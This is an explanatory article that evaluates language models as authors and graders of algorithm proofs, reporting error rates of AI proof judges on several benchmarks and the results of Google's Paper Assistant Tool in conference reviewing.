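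Both models made mistakes on the problem for which many student teams had already tried an incorrect greedy solution. A row of seats is divided into pairs. Each seat holds a computing student (C) or an arts student (A), or is empty (a dot). Students can move only into an empty seat next to their own, so they cannot pass each other. The program has to rearrange them so that every C shares a pair with an A, or report that this is impossible.

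R1's editorial treated the students as free to sit anywhere. According to the expert's summary, it filled the row with pairs of one A and one C and put the leftover As after them. The first sample in the problem, C.AAAC, is enough to refute this. It has two Cs and three As, so the method would put an A last, but the last student in the row is a C, and no A can get past that C.

GPT-5's mistake was harder to spot. Its editorial kept the students in order and went from left to right, pairing each student with the next one if one was an A and the other a C. Any neighbouring As left over could then share a pair. The expert's counterexample is the row A. AC AA CC AA, which has five pairs of seats. GPT-5's rule divides the students like this:

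A | AC | A | AC | CA | A

That takes six pairs of seats, one more than the row has, so the rule wrongly reports that the task is impossible. The following division needs only five:

AA | CA | AC | CA | A

The first C could pair with the A on either side. GPT-5's rule always pairs it with the A on the left, which leaves another A without a partner. This is the same kind of error as taking the largest coin first, and the official editorial fixes it the same way the coin table does, by calculating the fewest pairs of seats needed for the first student, then the first two, and so on. At each step, it tries seating the latest student with the previous one or, if the latest is an A, alone. For this row, the answer is five.

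The expert also marked two editorials as wrong because their methods were too slow. In one problem, the program has to compare a shape on a grid with rotated and shifted copies of itself and count the overlapping border cells. R1's editorial checks every cell of the grid for each position. This gives the right answer, but the editorial was wrong about the running time. The official solution checks only the border cells, which are few in this problem. On a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, that would mean checking a few thousand cells for each position instead of a million.

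An editorial's clarity is a poor guide to its correctness. For one problem about paths through a tree, the expert found R1's editorial correct and easier to follow than the official one. GPT-5's editorial for the same problem named the same general techniques as the official solution, but it was wrong because it counted along the path from the root to each node and left out the paths from that node to the leaves.

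### A right method with a wrong reason

The prompt for these editorials included an instruction to explain why the solution is correct and how it handles every case. The expert then marked whether the editorial was based on a correct understanding of the problem, which techniques it used and whether its method worked. The marking scheme had no separate label for whether the reasons were valid, so an editorial with a sound method and a false proof would count as correct.

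It is easy to construct an editorial that leads to a correct program but gives a false reason for it. Suppose an editorial recommends the greedy rule for coins 1, 2 and 4, where the rule always uses the fewest coins, and says that it works for every coin set that includes a 1. A program based on the editorial would pass any test for coins 1, 2 and 4. But the stated reason is false, because the rule fails for coins 1, 3 and 4, and a reader who believed it could later use the rule on coins for which it fails.

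The result of 15 correct editorials out of 22 means that at most 68% of the explanations had both a sound method and a sound argument. Running the code can't show whether the true share is lower, because the code contains the method but not the argument for it.

### An AI judge with the official solution in front of it

Marking editorials this carefully can take an expert several hours, so Hadhoud and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro label the editorials from all 19 models, using the official editorials as a reference. It agreed with the expert about the correctness of 18 of the 22 editorials, a kappa of 0.61. Only one expert marked them, so it isn't clear how often two experts would have agreed.

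The judge did less well on the details of the errors. It gave the same reason as the expert for five of the seven wrong editorials, but agreed on the error's severity for only three (kappa = 0.15).

The judge and the expert agreed on whether an editorial had misread its problem in 20 of 22 cases, or 91%, but this figure overstates how well the judge detected misreadings. The expert found only one editorial that got a crucial detail of its problem wrong. In that text, R1 had invented a condition that ruled out valid solutions. Given the 91% agreement and a kappa of −0.05, the judge must have missed this error and flagged one other editorial, which the expert had not. The judge may still have rejected R1's editorial for its method.

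Across all editorials, the judge's verdict helped predict whether the code would pass. The correlation ranged from 0.39 to 0.79 across models, where 1 would be a perfect match. A few editorials that the judge called wrong still led to accepted programs. The judge may have been mistaken, the coder may have corrected the method, or the tests may have missed a fault.

In all of these results, the judge could see the official editorial, which exists because somebody solved the problem before the contest. Of the 15 correct editorials, 11 used the official approach, so the judge could recognise most of them by comparing the two texts. The official editorial can also help the judge find the error in a wrong one. For the seating problem, it explains that two neighbouring Cs fix the pairs around them, which is a strong hint about where a rule that works from left to right could fail.

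Nobody has written such a text for a new algorithm. Writing one would mean proving that the algorithm works, which is what the judge is supposed to check. Comparing outputs with a slower program can expose wrong answers, but it can't show why the new algorithm's shortcut is valid. The judge would have to follow the argument and find any bad step for itself, as the expert did when inventing the row of nine students. The four correct editorials that departed from the official approach come closest to this situation, but four are too few to measure a judge's accuracy.

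In a small experiment, the team also had four open-weight models revise their editorials up to five times, guided only by their own assessments, before writing the code. This generally helped a little. Keeping the editorial fixed and revising the code after each test verdict helped more.

### Proofs in a university algorithms exam

University exams provide better evidence about the arguments, because graders mark the proof as well as the method. In *Assessing GPT Performance in a Proof-Based University-Level Course Under Blind Grading*, Ding, Soldà and colleagues (2025) added answers by GPT-4o and o1-preview, two OpenAI models from 2024, to the exam submissions in a third-year algorithms course at ETH Zurich. Each of two take-home exams had four exercises, and students had two weeks to design algorithms, prove them correct and analyse their running time. A member of the teaching team generated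 three answers per exercise with each model, chose the best and removed obvious signs of AI writing. The graders didn't know the experiment was taking place.

GPT-4o scored 46% on the first exam and 56% on the second, just below the pass marks of 50% and 60%. The newer o1-preview passed both, with 62% and 92%. On the second exam, it beat 58% of the 122 students. The graders' comments give a less flattering picture of the arguments:

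| Exercises, out of eight, with at least one | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Claim without enough justification | 7 | 3 |
| Wrong argument presented as valid | 6 | 1 |
| Mathematical error | 5 | 3 |

Only two of o1-preview's eight answers were free of all these faults. On the second exam, where it scored 92%, two of its four answers contained claims that it hadn't properly justified. Graders didn't always take off marks for such gaps, because the marking scheme didn't always require them to. So a high score doesn't guarantee a complete proof, even when people grade the argument.

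Both models are now two years old, and current ones would surely do much better. The sample is also small, with eight exercises and one submitted answer from each model per exercise. But the study leaves open how much the models relied on solutions they had already seen, which still matters for new algorithms. For one exercise, the instructor had disguised a well-known logic problem as a question about electrical circuits. GPT-4o struggled with it, while o1-preview identified the underlying problem and solved it well.

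Ding and colleagues then tried a textbook exercise that was stated incorrectly in both the book and its published corrections, and they could find no solution to it online. This time, o1-preview's answer to one part looked well reasoned at first glance, but its pieces didn't form a valid argument. The team suspects that the model did better when similar solutions were available online, though one exercise can't establish that.

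After the marking, the team told the graders about the experiment. All but one said they couldn't tell the AI answers from the students', even after learning which ones were the AI's. The graders found confident but wrong arguments the hardest to mark. They could confirm a correct solution by following its steps, but rejecting a plausible wrong one took considerably more time and effort because they had to find a way to disprove it.

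## How accurately do AI judges grade written proofs?

The exam experiment at ETH Zurich covered only eight exercises. Much larger collections of graded proofs now exist, but nearly all come from general mathematics, and many from school olympiads. Only one of the studies described here lists algorithms as a separate subject.

The studies all use roughly the same method. Researchers collect proofs, usually written by language models, and compare the grades that experts and AI judges give them. In some studies, the experts mark each proof as correct or incorrect. In others, they score it from 0 to 7, as at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and the researchers either compare the scores directly or set a pass mark and compare verdicts. In a few, the experts label every step. The AI judge may also receive a reference solution or a marking scheme that lists what each part of the proof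 is worth.

Experts also disagree with each other, which limits how closely any judge can match them. *GTBench* (2026), a set of graph theory problems, uses three experienced graders to each mark the answers to all 11 of its graduate-level proof problems, on the grounds that an AI judge alone can't grade them reliably. The kappa between a grader and the judge can then be compared with the kappa between each pair of graders.

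### Judges in 2025

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov et al., June 2025) contains human verdicts on 5,062 proofs that six language models wrote for 1,010 competition problems, most of them at school level. All 13 graders had competed at the IMO or reached the last stages of selection for it. Two graders independently marked about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. If their mistakes were independent, each grader was wrong about 5% of the time, since 0.95² + 0.05² is about 0.905.

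A later revision added OpenAI's GPT-5 as a judge. GPT-5 matched the human verdict on 89.3% of 292 test proofs, and the majority of five GPT-5 verdicts matched on 90.8%. Dekoninck and colleagues concluded that language models had reached human level at this task. That conclusion is fair for the best judge on these proofs, although the human figure comes from a different sample of the same collection.

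The weaker judges' accuracy scores made them look better than they were, because only 36% of the test proofs were correct. A judge that rejected every proof without reading it would have scored 64%, which is higher than GPT-4.1's 61.4%.

### What 90% agreement can hide

Raw agreement with experts is more misleading when fewer proofs are correct. Experts passed only 94 (21.6%) of the 435 olympiad proofs in ProofBench, all written by language models. A judge that rejects every proof would therefore agree with the experts 78.4% of the time but have a kappa of 0.

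High agreement doesn't guarantee high precision either. Consider a judge that accepts 90% of correct proofs and 10% of wrong ones. It gives the right verdict 90% of the time, whatever the mix of proofs. But if a share s of the proofs is correct, its precision is

0.9s / (0.9s + 0.1(1 − s)).

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct proofs and 10% of wrong ones, and it reads 1,000 proofs. If half are correct, it accepts 450 correct proofs and 50 wrong ones, so its precision is 90%. If only one in twenty is correct, it accepts 45 correct proofs and 95 wrong ones, so its precision is 32% and about two-thirds of the proofs it accepts are wrong. To reach 90% precision again, it would have to accept only 5 of the 950 wrong proofs, a false acceptance rate of about 0.5%. A model could realistically get only one proof in twenty right when it makes many attempts at a problem it can barely solve.

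Kappa reflects some of the change, falling from 0.80 to 0.43, even though the judge is no worse at reading proofs. Kappa is therefore hard to compare between collections with different shares of correct proofs. The rates of false acceptance and false rejection are more useful, because readers can combine them with their own estimate of the share of proofs that are correct. These rates can still vary a lot between collections, depending on how hard the errors are to spot.

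### Cheap judges with a reference solution

In August 2026, independent researcher Benjamin Grayzel tested whether inexpensive open-weight models could grade written proofs. The experiments in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* used ProofBench and IMO-GradingBench, a collection of 1,000 proofs for 30 olympiad-style problems. Each judge saw the problem, a reference solution and the proof, but not the problem's marking scheme. It had to give the proof 0, 1, 6 or 7 marks, and 6 was the pass mark.

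The error rates in this table follow from the published precision figures and the shares of correct proofs accepted.

| Judge | IMO-GradingBench: kappa | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected | ProofBench: kappa | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.717 | 10% | 19% | 0.609 | 5% | 39% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.668 | 18% | 11% | 0.684 | 11% | 14% |
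| Gemma-4-31B | 0.604 | 28% | 5% | 0.730 | 8% | 15% |

The judges' ranking reverses between the two collections. Gemma has the lowest kappa on the first and the highest on the second, so a good result on one benchmark is weak evidence about which judge to choose for other proofs. All three were more lenient on IMO-GradingBench, where more of the proofs were correct.

Grayzel also compared the cheap models with two expensive ones on 200 of the IMO-GradingBench proofs. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the human verdict on 87.5% of them in the best of its four runs, and on 85.1% on average. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed on 85.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 84%, each in a single run. Even GPT-OSS-120B's average was statistically no more than five points worse than either expensive model. Grading all 200 proofs cost 32 cents with GPT-OSS-120B and $32.45 with Opus. The expensive models may still be better at ranking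 proofs by quality, since their marks correlated slightly more closely with the human ones.

Some of the false acceptances were of proofs that the human graders considered mostly correct. All three cheap judges passed 45 proofs on IMO-GradingBench that the human graders had failed, and 32 of those had a human mark of 4 or 5. The judges couldn't give a 4 or 5, so they had to choose between 1 and 6 for a mostly correct proof with a gap. Accepting such a proof may matter little when comparing models on contest problems, but for an algorithm, the gap could be where the method fails, as with the false step in the coin proof.

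Other disputed grades may reflect different standards. Grayzel had GPT-5.5 mark 40 disputed proofs without seeing either side's marks, and it sided with the human grader on 22 and the cheap judges on 18. Its decisions often depended on conventions, such as whether a contestant may cite a classical theorem without proving it.

### University proofs that are hard to judge

Judges did much worse in a July 2026 study of university mathematics. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, chose proofs with errors that are easy to miss. They had a fairly small model judge each candidate proof several times and kept only the proofs on which its verdicts varied. This left 888 proofs by language models.

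Experts with doctoral-level training read each proof to the end and separated fatal errors from ones that a small correction would fix. Stopping at the first mistake would have missed some fatal errors, because language models often make a harmless mistake before the one that ruins the proof. The AI judges saw only the problem and the proof.

| Judge | Correct proofs accepted | Wrong proofs rejected | Wrong proofs rejected for the right reason |
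|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0% |

Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 62% of the wrong proofs and GPT-5.5 accepted 27%. At GPT-5.5's error rates, about 75% of the proofs it accepted would be correct if half of all the proofs submitted were correct, and about 13% if one in twenty were.

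For the last column, another model compared each judge's explanation with the expert's notes, and human checkers agreed with 96.7% of its assessments. GPT-5.5 missed the real error or explained it inadequately in about a quarter of the proofs it correctly rejected. Someone using such an explanation to repair the proof could change the wrong step.

The share of wrong proofs that GPT-OSS-120B accepted varied widely between tests. With a reference solution, it accepted 18% on IMO-GradingBench and 11% on ProofBench. In Kong and colleagues' study, it accepted 61%. The studies differ in the level of mathematics, the prompt, the reference solution and the selection of proofs, so it isn't clear how much each difference contributed. The selection probably matters a lot, since Kong and colleagues had removed the proofs that were easy to judge.

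The strictest judges also rejected correct proofs. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 in the sample used for error analysis, and in 94 of these cases it treated something minor, such as a conventional omission or an equivalent way of stating a result, as a real error. Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a much weaker model, rejected only 17 correct proofs but accepted 251 wrong ones, while GPT-5.5 accepted 112.

Skill at writing proofs seems to help a model reject wrong ones. Kong and colleagues measured how well models proved the statements in 31 doctoral-exam problems and how well they judged other proofs of them. Across 11 model settings, the rank correlation between proving skill and rejecting wrong proofs for the right reason was 0.78, where 1 would mean an identical order. The correlation between proving skill and accepting correct proofs was −0.49, which could be chance with so few settings. GPT-5.5 was the best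 prover but accepted only 53% of the correct proofs.

### When the errors cancel out

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) covers 272 problems in ten university subjects, including algorithms. Five models wrote the proofs, and 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours marking them from 0 to 1, with 0.9 as the pass mark. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. Seven AI judges then marked the same proofs using a rubric for each problem, which describes the kind of proof that earns each mark.

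DeepSeek-V3 accepted 39.6% of the proofs the experts had failed and rejected 12.3% of those they had passed. These errors largely cancelled out, so its overall pass rate of 72.2% was still the closest of the seven to the experts'.

GPT-5.2 Pro, which Gonzalez and colleagues consider their strongest judge, accepted 38.0% of the proofs that the experts had failed. It passed 74.1% of all proofs. Together, these figures imply that it agreed with the experts on about 82% of proofs, a kappa of roughly 0.56. Llama 4 Maverick accepted 74.8% of the failed proofs and, by the same calculation, agreed with the experts on 74% of all proofs, not much more than the 68% that a judge would get by accepting everything.

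In one of the algorithms problems, a small difference can separate a passing proof from a failing one. The problem concerns a graph with n vertices, in which any n/2 vertices together have at least n/2 + αn neighbours, for some fixed α above zero. Given k sets of at least (1 − α)n vertices each, the task is to prove that a path can visit the sets in order.

The standard proof shows by induction that at least n/2 vertices in each set are reachable by such a path. Any n/2 reachable vertices have at least n/2 + αn neighbours, and the next set leaves out at most αn vertices, so at least n/2 of those neighbours lie in the next set. Working backwards from the last set then gives the path.

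Under the rubric, a proof that leaves out working backwards at the end gets 0.9 and passes. The problem's condition covers only sets of exactly n/2 vertices, so a proof that applies it to a larger set without first choosing n/2 of that set's vertices gets 0.75 and fails. The grader may still award 0.9 if the proof makes clear elsewhere that a larger set has at least as many neighbours, but two careful graders could easily disagree about whether a proof has made this clear.

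In algorithms, some judges marked slightly lower than the experts, Grok 4 by 0.07 on average and Gemini 3 Pro by 0.05. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that these judges penalise correct pseudocode written in an unfamiliar way, but they don't test this. These small average differences don't show that the individual verdicts were accurate, since generous and harsh marks cancel out here too. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick marked 0.36 too high on average and Qwen 2.5 Max 0.30 too high.

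### Marks out of seven

Assigning the right mark to a proof is harder than judging whether it is correct. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (October 2026), Ospanov, Feng and colleagues tested 20 models on 48 solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They started from correct solutions and added errors that should reduce the mark by a chosen amount. The most common errors were logical gaps, followed by misapplied theorems. Two experts then marked the resulting solutions.

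The main measure is quadratic weighted kappa. Like ordinary kappa, it corrects for chance, but it also takes account of how far apart two marks are:

1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

Each disagreement is weighted by the square of the difference between the marks, so a three-mark difference counts nine times as much as a one-mark difference. The two experts' agreement was 0.76 on this measure. They gave the same mark on 58% of the proofs and were within one mark of each other on 85%.

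No model reached 0.70, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme. The best result without them was 0.53. The best models that had them gave exactly the right mark about 40% of the time. Most judges were too generous, GPT-5 by about one mark on average and Gemini 3 Pro by about 1.4. With only 48 proofs, small differences between models mean little, but the gap between the experts and the best model without a reference solution or marking scheme is large.

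Some models graded worse when given a reference solution and marking scheme. Qwen3.5-27B averaged 0.29 with them and 0.45 without them. Ospanov and colleagues found that smaller models often failed to follow the reference solution, and that the marking scheme made them more likely to award most of the marks on each of its lines.

Planting errors by hand is slow, so Ospanov and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.6 do it. The model wrote a flawed proof to match a target score, then criticised and revised it until the errors fitted that score. When experts checked 50 of these proofs, their marks were within one point of the target 83% of the time. These proofs were somewhat easier for the AI judges to grade than the handmade ones, so the judges' results on them may overstate their accuracy.

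### Making the judge argue for every mark

Ospanov and colleagues built MABGrader to improve the grading without retraining the models. It treats the eight possible marks as a "multi-armed bandit", a standard problem in which a gambler must divide a limited number of tries between the slot machine that has paid best so far and others that might turn out to be better.

First, the model writes a case for each mark from 0 to 7. Then, in each round, the grader picks one mark and the same model rates how fair the case for it is, which becomes a score between 0 and 1. After trying every mark once, the grader picks the one with the highest value of

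average score + c√(2 ln t / n),

where t is the round and n is the number of times the model has already rated that mark. The second term is larger for marks with few ratings, so one unlucky rating doesn't rule a mark out. The constant c, set to 0.25 in the main experiment, controls how strong this effect is. Of the 16 rounds, the first eight try each mark once, and the rest go mainly to the marks that still look plausible.

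The table compares MABGrader with the most common of 16 marks from ProofGrader, an earlier grading prompt. Both had the reference solution and marking scheme. The figures are quadratic weighted kappas.

| Model | ProofGrader, most common of 16 marks | MABGrader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

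The paper reports an average relative improvement of 26.4% across the four graders. The strongest of them did not improve, and all four stayed below the experts' 0.76. Qwen3.5-27B's grades went from almost two marks too high on average to one mark too low.

MABGrader also needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, because the model checks the argument for awarding each mark against them. Ospanov and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out most uses beyond competitions, including peer review of new theorems.

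### Finding the step that fails

To repair a proof, an author needs to know where it goes wrong. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for recent olympiad-level problems. Experts spent more than 500 hours labeling all 1,860 steps. They marked 42% of the steps as wrong, meaning that the step contained a mistake, lacked enough support or depended on an earlier mistake.

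The study tested 29 judges and reported their balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct items accepted and the share of wrong items rejected. When labelling steps or whole solutions, a judge that always gives the same answer scores 50%, however many of them are correct.

| Judge | Each step | Whole solution | First wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.5% | 89.7% | 70.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4% | 85.7% | 52.5% |
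| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6% | 78.2% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.2% | 58.9% | 52.4% |

GPT-5 was much better at recognising a wrong solution than at finding where it first went wrong. A judge can reject a wrong solution by objecting to a single step, and it gets credit even if that step is correct and the error is elsewhere. Kong and colleagues similarly found that judges often reject a wrong proof without identifying the real error.

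The weaker judges marked nearly every step as correct. The published scores for GPT-4.1 imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and caught only about 14% of the wrong ones.

Older benchmarks didn't reveal this weakness. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a model trained to score mathematical steps, got 78.3 on an earlier test of finding the first error but 37.3 on this one. The earlier test used easier problems, most of which had a single final answer, and solutions from weaker models. The judges in this study date from 2025, so current models would probably do better on the same solutions, but they also write the proofs that now need checking.

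### How much does a reference solution help?

A new algorithm usually has no reference proof, so tests that don't give the judge one are more relevant. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (April 2026), Naik, Shabadi and colleagues tested two leading models and four smaller open-weight ones on three collections of olympiad proofs, without giving them reference solutions. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

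The smaller models' main weakness was accepting wrong proofs, which the paper calls false negatives rather than the usual false positives. On average, their false acceptance rate was 13.3 percentage points higher than the leading models', while their false rejection rate was only 1.1 points higher. They also gave inconsistent verdicts more often when asked to judge the same proof three times.

The wording of the prompt mattered as much as the choice of model. A prompt telling judges to check the proof strictly, step by step, made them reject many correct proofs and lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3%. Naik and colleagues think that judges checking one step at a time may object to something that the rest of the proof resolves. A prompt can lower the false acceptance rate simply by making a judge reject more proofs, so a low rate is not enough to show that the judge understands them.

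Grayzel points out that cheap judges trailed the leading ones by up to about ten points in this study but kept up with them in another study, where they had a reference solution. That would make sense if the reference supplies some of the reasoning that a weaker judge can't do. The comparison is indirect, though, because the two studies used different prompts, mostly different models and different pass marks.

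Dekoninck and colleagues tested eight judges with and without the official solution and found little difference in accuracy. Having the solution changed accuracy by between −2.7 and +4.7 points, and by −0.3 for GPT-5. The judges may have been able to solve many of these problems themselves, or have seen the solutions in training. They wouldn't have seen the proof for a new algorithm in training, and they might not be able to work it out themselves.

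Some researchers avoid the difficulty by choosing problems with a known final answer. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2026) used 382 such competition problems, so a cheap judge could reject any solution with the wrong answer before checking whether the argument was complete. On 200 solutions, this procedure was 93.5% accurate against GPT-5.4's verdicts, with people settling the disagreements.

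## How do AI judges do on proofs about algorithms in research and teaching?

A new research paper has no reference solution, so anyone checking its proofs has to work from the paper itself. In autumn 2025, Google tried an AI judge on drafts for the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference whose papers prove theorems about algorithms and the limits of computation. Authors could get an AI review of their draft before the final deadline. Google now calls the system the Paper Assistant Tool (PAT).

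Taking part was optional. Under the rules of STOC's *Experimental Program*, only the authors and the trial's organisers could see the reviews, so the reviews did not directly influence which papers the conference accepted. Cohen-Addad and Woodruff (2025) report in *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* that authors opted in for more than 80% of the papers submitted by the end of the trial. That figure excludes papers submitted between the trial's cut-off on 1 November and the final deadline.

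The STOC version looked only for mathematical mistakes. It ran on an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a Google model that explores several lines of reasoning at once. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version that also handles experiments. One AI agent divides the paper into segments, such as the theory or the experiments, and gives the harder segments more computing time. Other agents check one segment each, with the whole paper available for context. A final agent merges their reports, removes duplicates and searches the web to check that the papers and theorems mentioned in the reports exist.

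A single call to a model can run out of room for reasoning before it has checked a long paper, but calling the model many times produces more false alarms. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a model that lists ten possible problems per run and has a 10% chance each time of finding a critical error. Ten runs give the paper's authors about 100 warnings to read, of which, on average, one identifies the critical error. If the runs are independent, there is still a 35% chance that all ten miss it.

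### What the authors reported

Google surveyed authors after the STOC trial and again after a larger one in January 2026 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). These are the results given by Jayaram and colleagues:

| Authors' answers | STOC (124 responses) | ICML (733 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Would use PAT again | 97% | 92.1% |
| Feedback very or mostly helpful | 92.7% | 90.7% |
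| Feedback made the paper clearer | 85.1% | 87.0% |
| Feedback mostly or all grounded | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| PAT found a significant theory error that took over an hour to fix | 11.6% | 35.4% |

Of the STOC respondents, 55.8% rated the feedback as mostly "grounded", meaning factual. Jayaram and colleagues call this a strong positive result, but about 44% did not give that rating. Some false alarms were predictable, since STOC had warned authors that the model lacked knowledge of "folklore" results, which specialists use without proving them, and might flag steps that relied on them.

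The 11.6% comes to about 14 people. One reported an "embarrassingly simple bug that evaded us for months", and fixing it meant changing the paper and adding seven or eight pages. Vijay Vazirani, a professor at the University of California, Irvine, said that PAT had found a subtle but fatal bug in an algorithm in time to fix it. Jason Li, of Carnegie Mellon University, had an error with an easy fix that took two hours to write up. The survey figure therefore includes both wrong algorithms and correct algorithms whose proofs needed a repair.

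Jayaram and colleagues think the ICML figure is higher because machine learning papers may be less rigorous about theory. They describe it as more than one in three respondents' papers, which is too broad because the 35.4% reported in *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program* (Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues) refers only to authors whose papers contained theory.

The two accounts also differ on how many ICML authors found the feedback very or mostly helpful. The retrospective reports 73.3% of 869 responses, or about 637 people, while the later paper reports 90.7% of 733 responses, or about 665 people. Dropping some of the 869 responses can't have raised the number of satisfied authors, so either the two figures are based on different answers or one of them is wrong.

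### The errors that PAT missed

The survey can't show how many errors PAT missed, because authors can report only the errors that it found. Suppose that each paper has at most one serious error. If PAT catches 90% of these errors, the 11.6% means that about 13% of the papers had one and about 1% still had one after the review. If PAT catches only half, the same 11.6% means that about 23% had one and almost 12% still did.

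The respondents may also be unrepresentative. PAT reviewed about 4,500 ICML papers, so the 869 responses cover at most a fifth of them, and authors may have been more likely to respond if the tool caught an embarrassing mistake.

People who have read a paper can notice some of what an AI judge missed. *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI* reports that, among reviewers and conference chairs who had seen AI reviews, 46.6% agreed that the AI had found concerns a human reviewer would have difficulty catching, and 49.4% agreed that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. These answers are about peer review in general, so the missed points may not be errors in proofs.

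To measure missed errors directly, Jayaram and colleagues used SPOT, a collection of papers whose errors had led to corrections or retractions. They selected 26 mathematics and computer science papers with 29 known errors in equations or proofs. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of the errors (55.2%), and PAT, using the same model, found 26 (89.7%). In a paper on Banach spaces, the single call accepted a false claim, while PAT constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem.

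The test included only 29 errors, so the 95% confidence interval for PAT's detection rate runs from about 73% to 98%. That rate doesn't apply to the STOC and ICML reviews, which used an older model. The errors were also public before Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and PAT can search the web, so some of the answers may have been in the model's training data or PAT's search results. Jayaram and colleagues don't report checking for this.

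The larger problem is that the experiment didn't measure false alarms. A tool that flagged every lemma as wrong would have found all 29 errors. Jayaram and colleagues conclude that a single AI check of each new paper by the preprint server arXiv would have caught more than half of the errors in these papers before submission. But the authors would also have had to recognise the correct warnings among all the others.

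In *Making Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (September 2026), Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues announced a newer version of the tool for another machine learning conference and warned that it might flag correct statements and miss real flaws.

Some conferences now use AI in peer review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, 2026) describes a pilot in which the AI conference AAAI gave every main-track paper a clearly labelled AI review. AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, is giving every submission to its 2027 meeting an AI review focused on factual correctness. False alarms could do more harm in peer review, because reviewers and chairs know a paper less well than its authors do and may find it harder to dismiss a plausible objection.

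### A flaw in a cryptography paper

In December 2025, the cryptographers Ziyi Guan and Eylon Yogev posted the paper *SNARGs for NP from LWE*. A SNARG, short for "succinct non-interactive argument", is a very short certificate that a computation is correct. A phone could use one to check a server's work without repeating it. A SNARG scheme is secure if no cheater with realistic computing power can make a valid certificate for a false statement.

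Security proofs usually assume that some mathematical problem is too hard to solve. Guan and Yogev claimed that their proof relied only on "learning with errors" (LWE), a standard problem that cryptographers believe is hard even for quantum computers. Researchers had wanted such a result for decades. *When LLM Review Cryptography Papers* (Mohnblatt, 2026), a post for the security firm zkSecurity, reports that cryptographers celebrated the paper.

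*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (Woodruff, Cohen-Addad et al., 2026) describes what happened next, in a chapter that Guan and Yogev helped to write. As an experiment, the team gave the paper to an internal Google model and prompted it to review the paper, criticise and revise its review, and then do this again. The final review identified a mismatch between a definition in the paper and the construction that was supposed to satisfy it.

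The construction uses a random value to turn a long proof into a short digest, called a shadow. A verifier reads only a few places in the long proof. The definition requires two valid proofs that match in those places to have the same shadow for *every* random value. The construction guarantees this only for *almost every* random value, but the security argument relies on the stronger condition.

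Suppose there are 1,000 possible random values, and any two matching proofs have different shadows for just one value. A randomly chosen value then works for a given pair of proofs 99.9% of the time. But each pair may fail on a different value, so among 1,000 pairs there may be no value that works for all of them. A cheater can search for a combination that fails, much as the CodeHacker agent searched for strings with matching hash values. In the SNARG, such a failure could let the cheater forge a certificate for a false statement.

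Two outside cryptographers, Aayush Jain and Zhengzhong Jin, read the paper and the AI review. They confirmed that the security argument fails without the stronger condition, so the paper hadn't proved its main theorem. They also found that the review included some less relevant issues.

Guan and Yogev agreed the error was real and added a note in red to the paper. Mohnblatt recalls that Guan announced the bug on X within days of the celebration and said the two of them didn't know how to fix it. They then withdrew the claim that LWE was enough.

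Much of the work survived. In the latest version of *Micali's SNARG, Function Vector Commitments, and Fiat–Shamir* (2025, last revised September 2026), Guan and Yogev prove a SNARG secure by assuming both LWE and a special commitment scheme, a way to fix data in advance without sending all of it. So far they can build that scheme only from strong assumptions, and they name building it from weaker ones as a goal for future research.

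The case is good evidence that an AI judge can find a serious error in a new proof without a reference solution, even an error that two specialists had missed in their own work. The error was probably well suited to an AI judge because the paper contained both the definition and the construction, so finding the mismatch didn't require unwritten knowledge of the field.

This example is weak evidence of how often such reviews are right. Woodruff and colleagues were collecting successful examples, and they don't report how many other papers the model reviewed this way or how many correct proofs it rejected. Mohnblatt also asks about false alarms. The team also needed two specialists to confirm the important objection.

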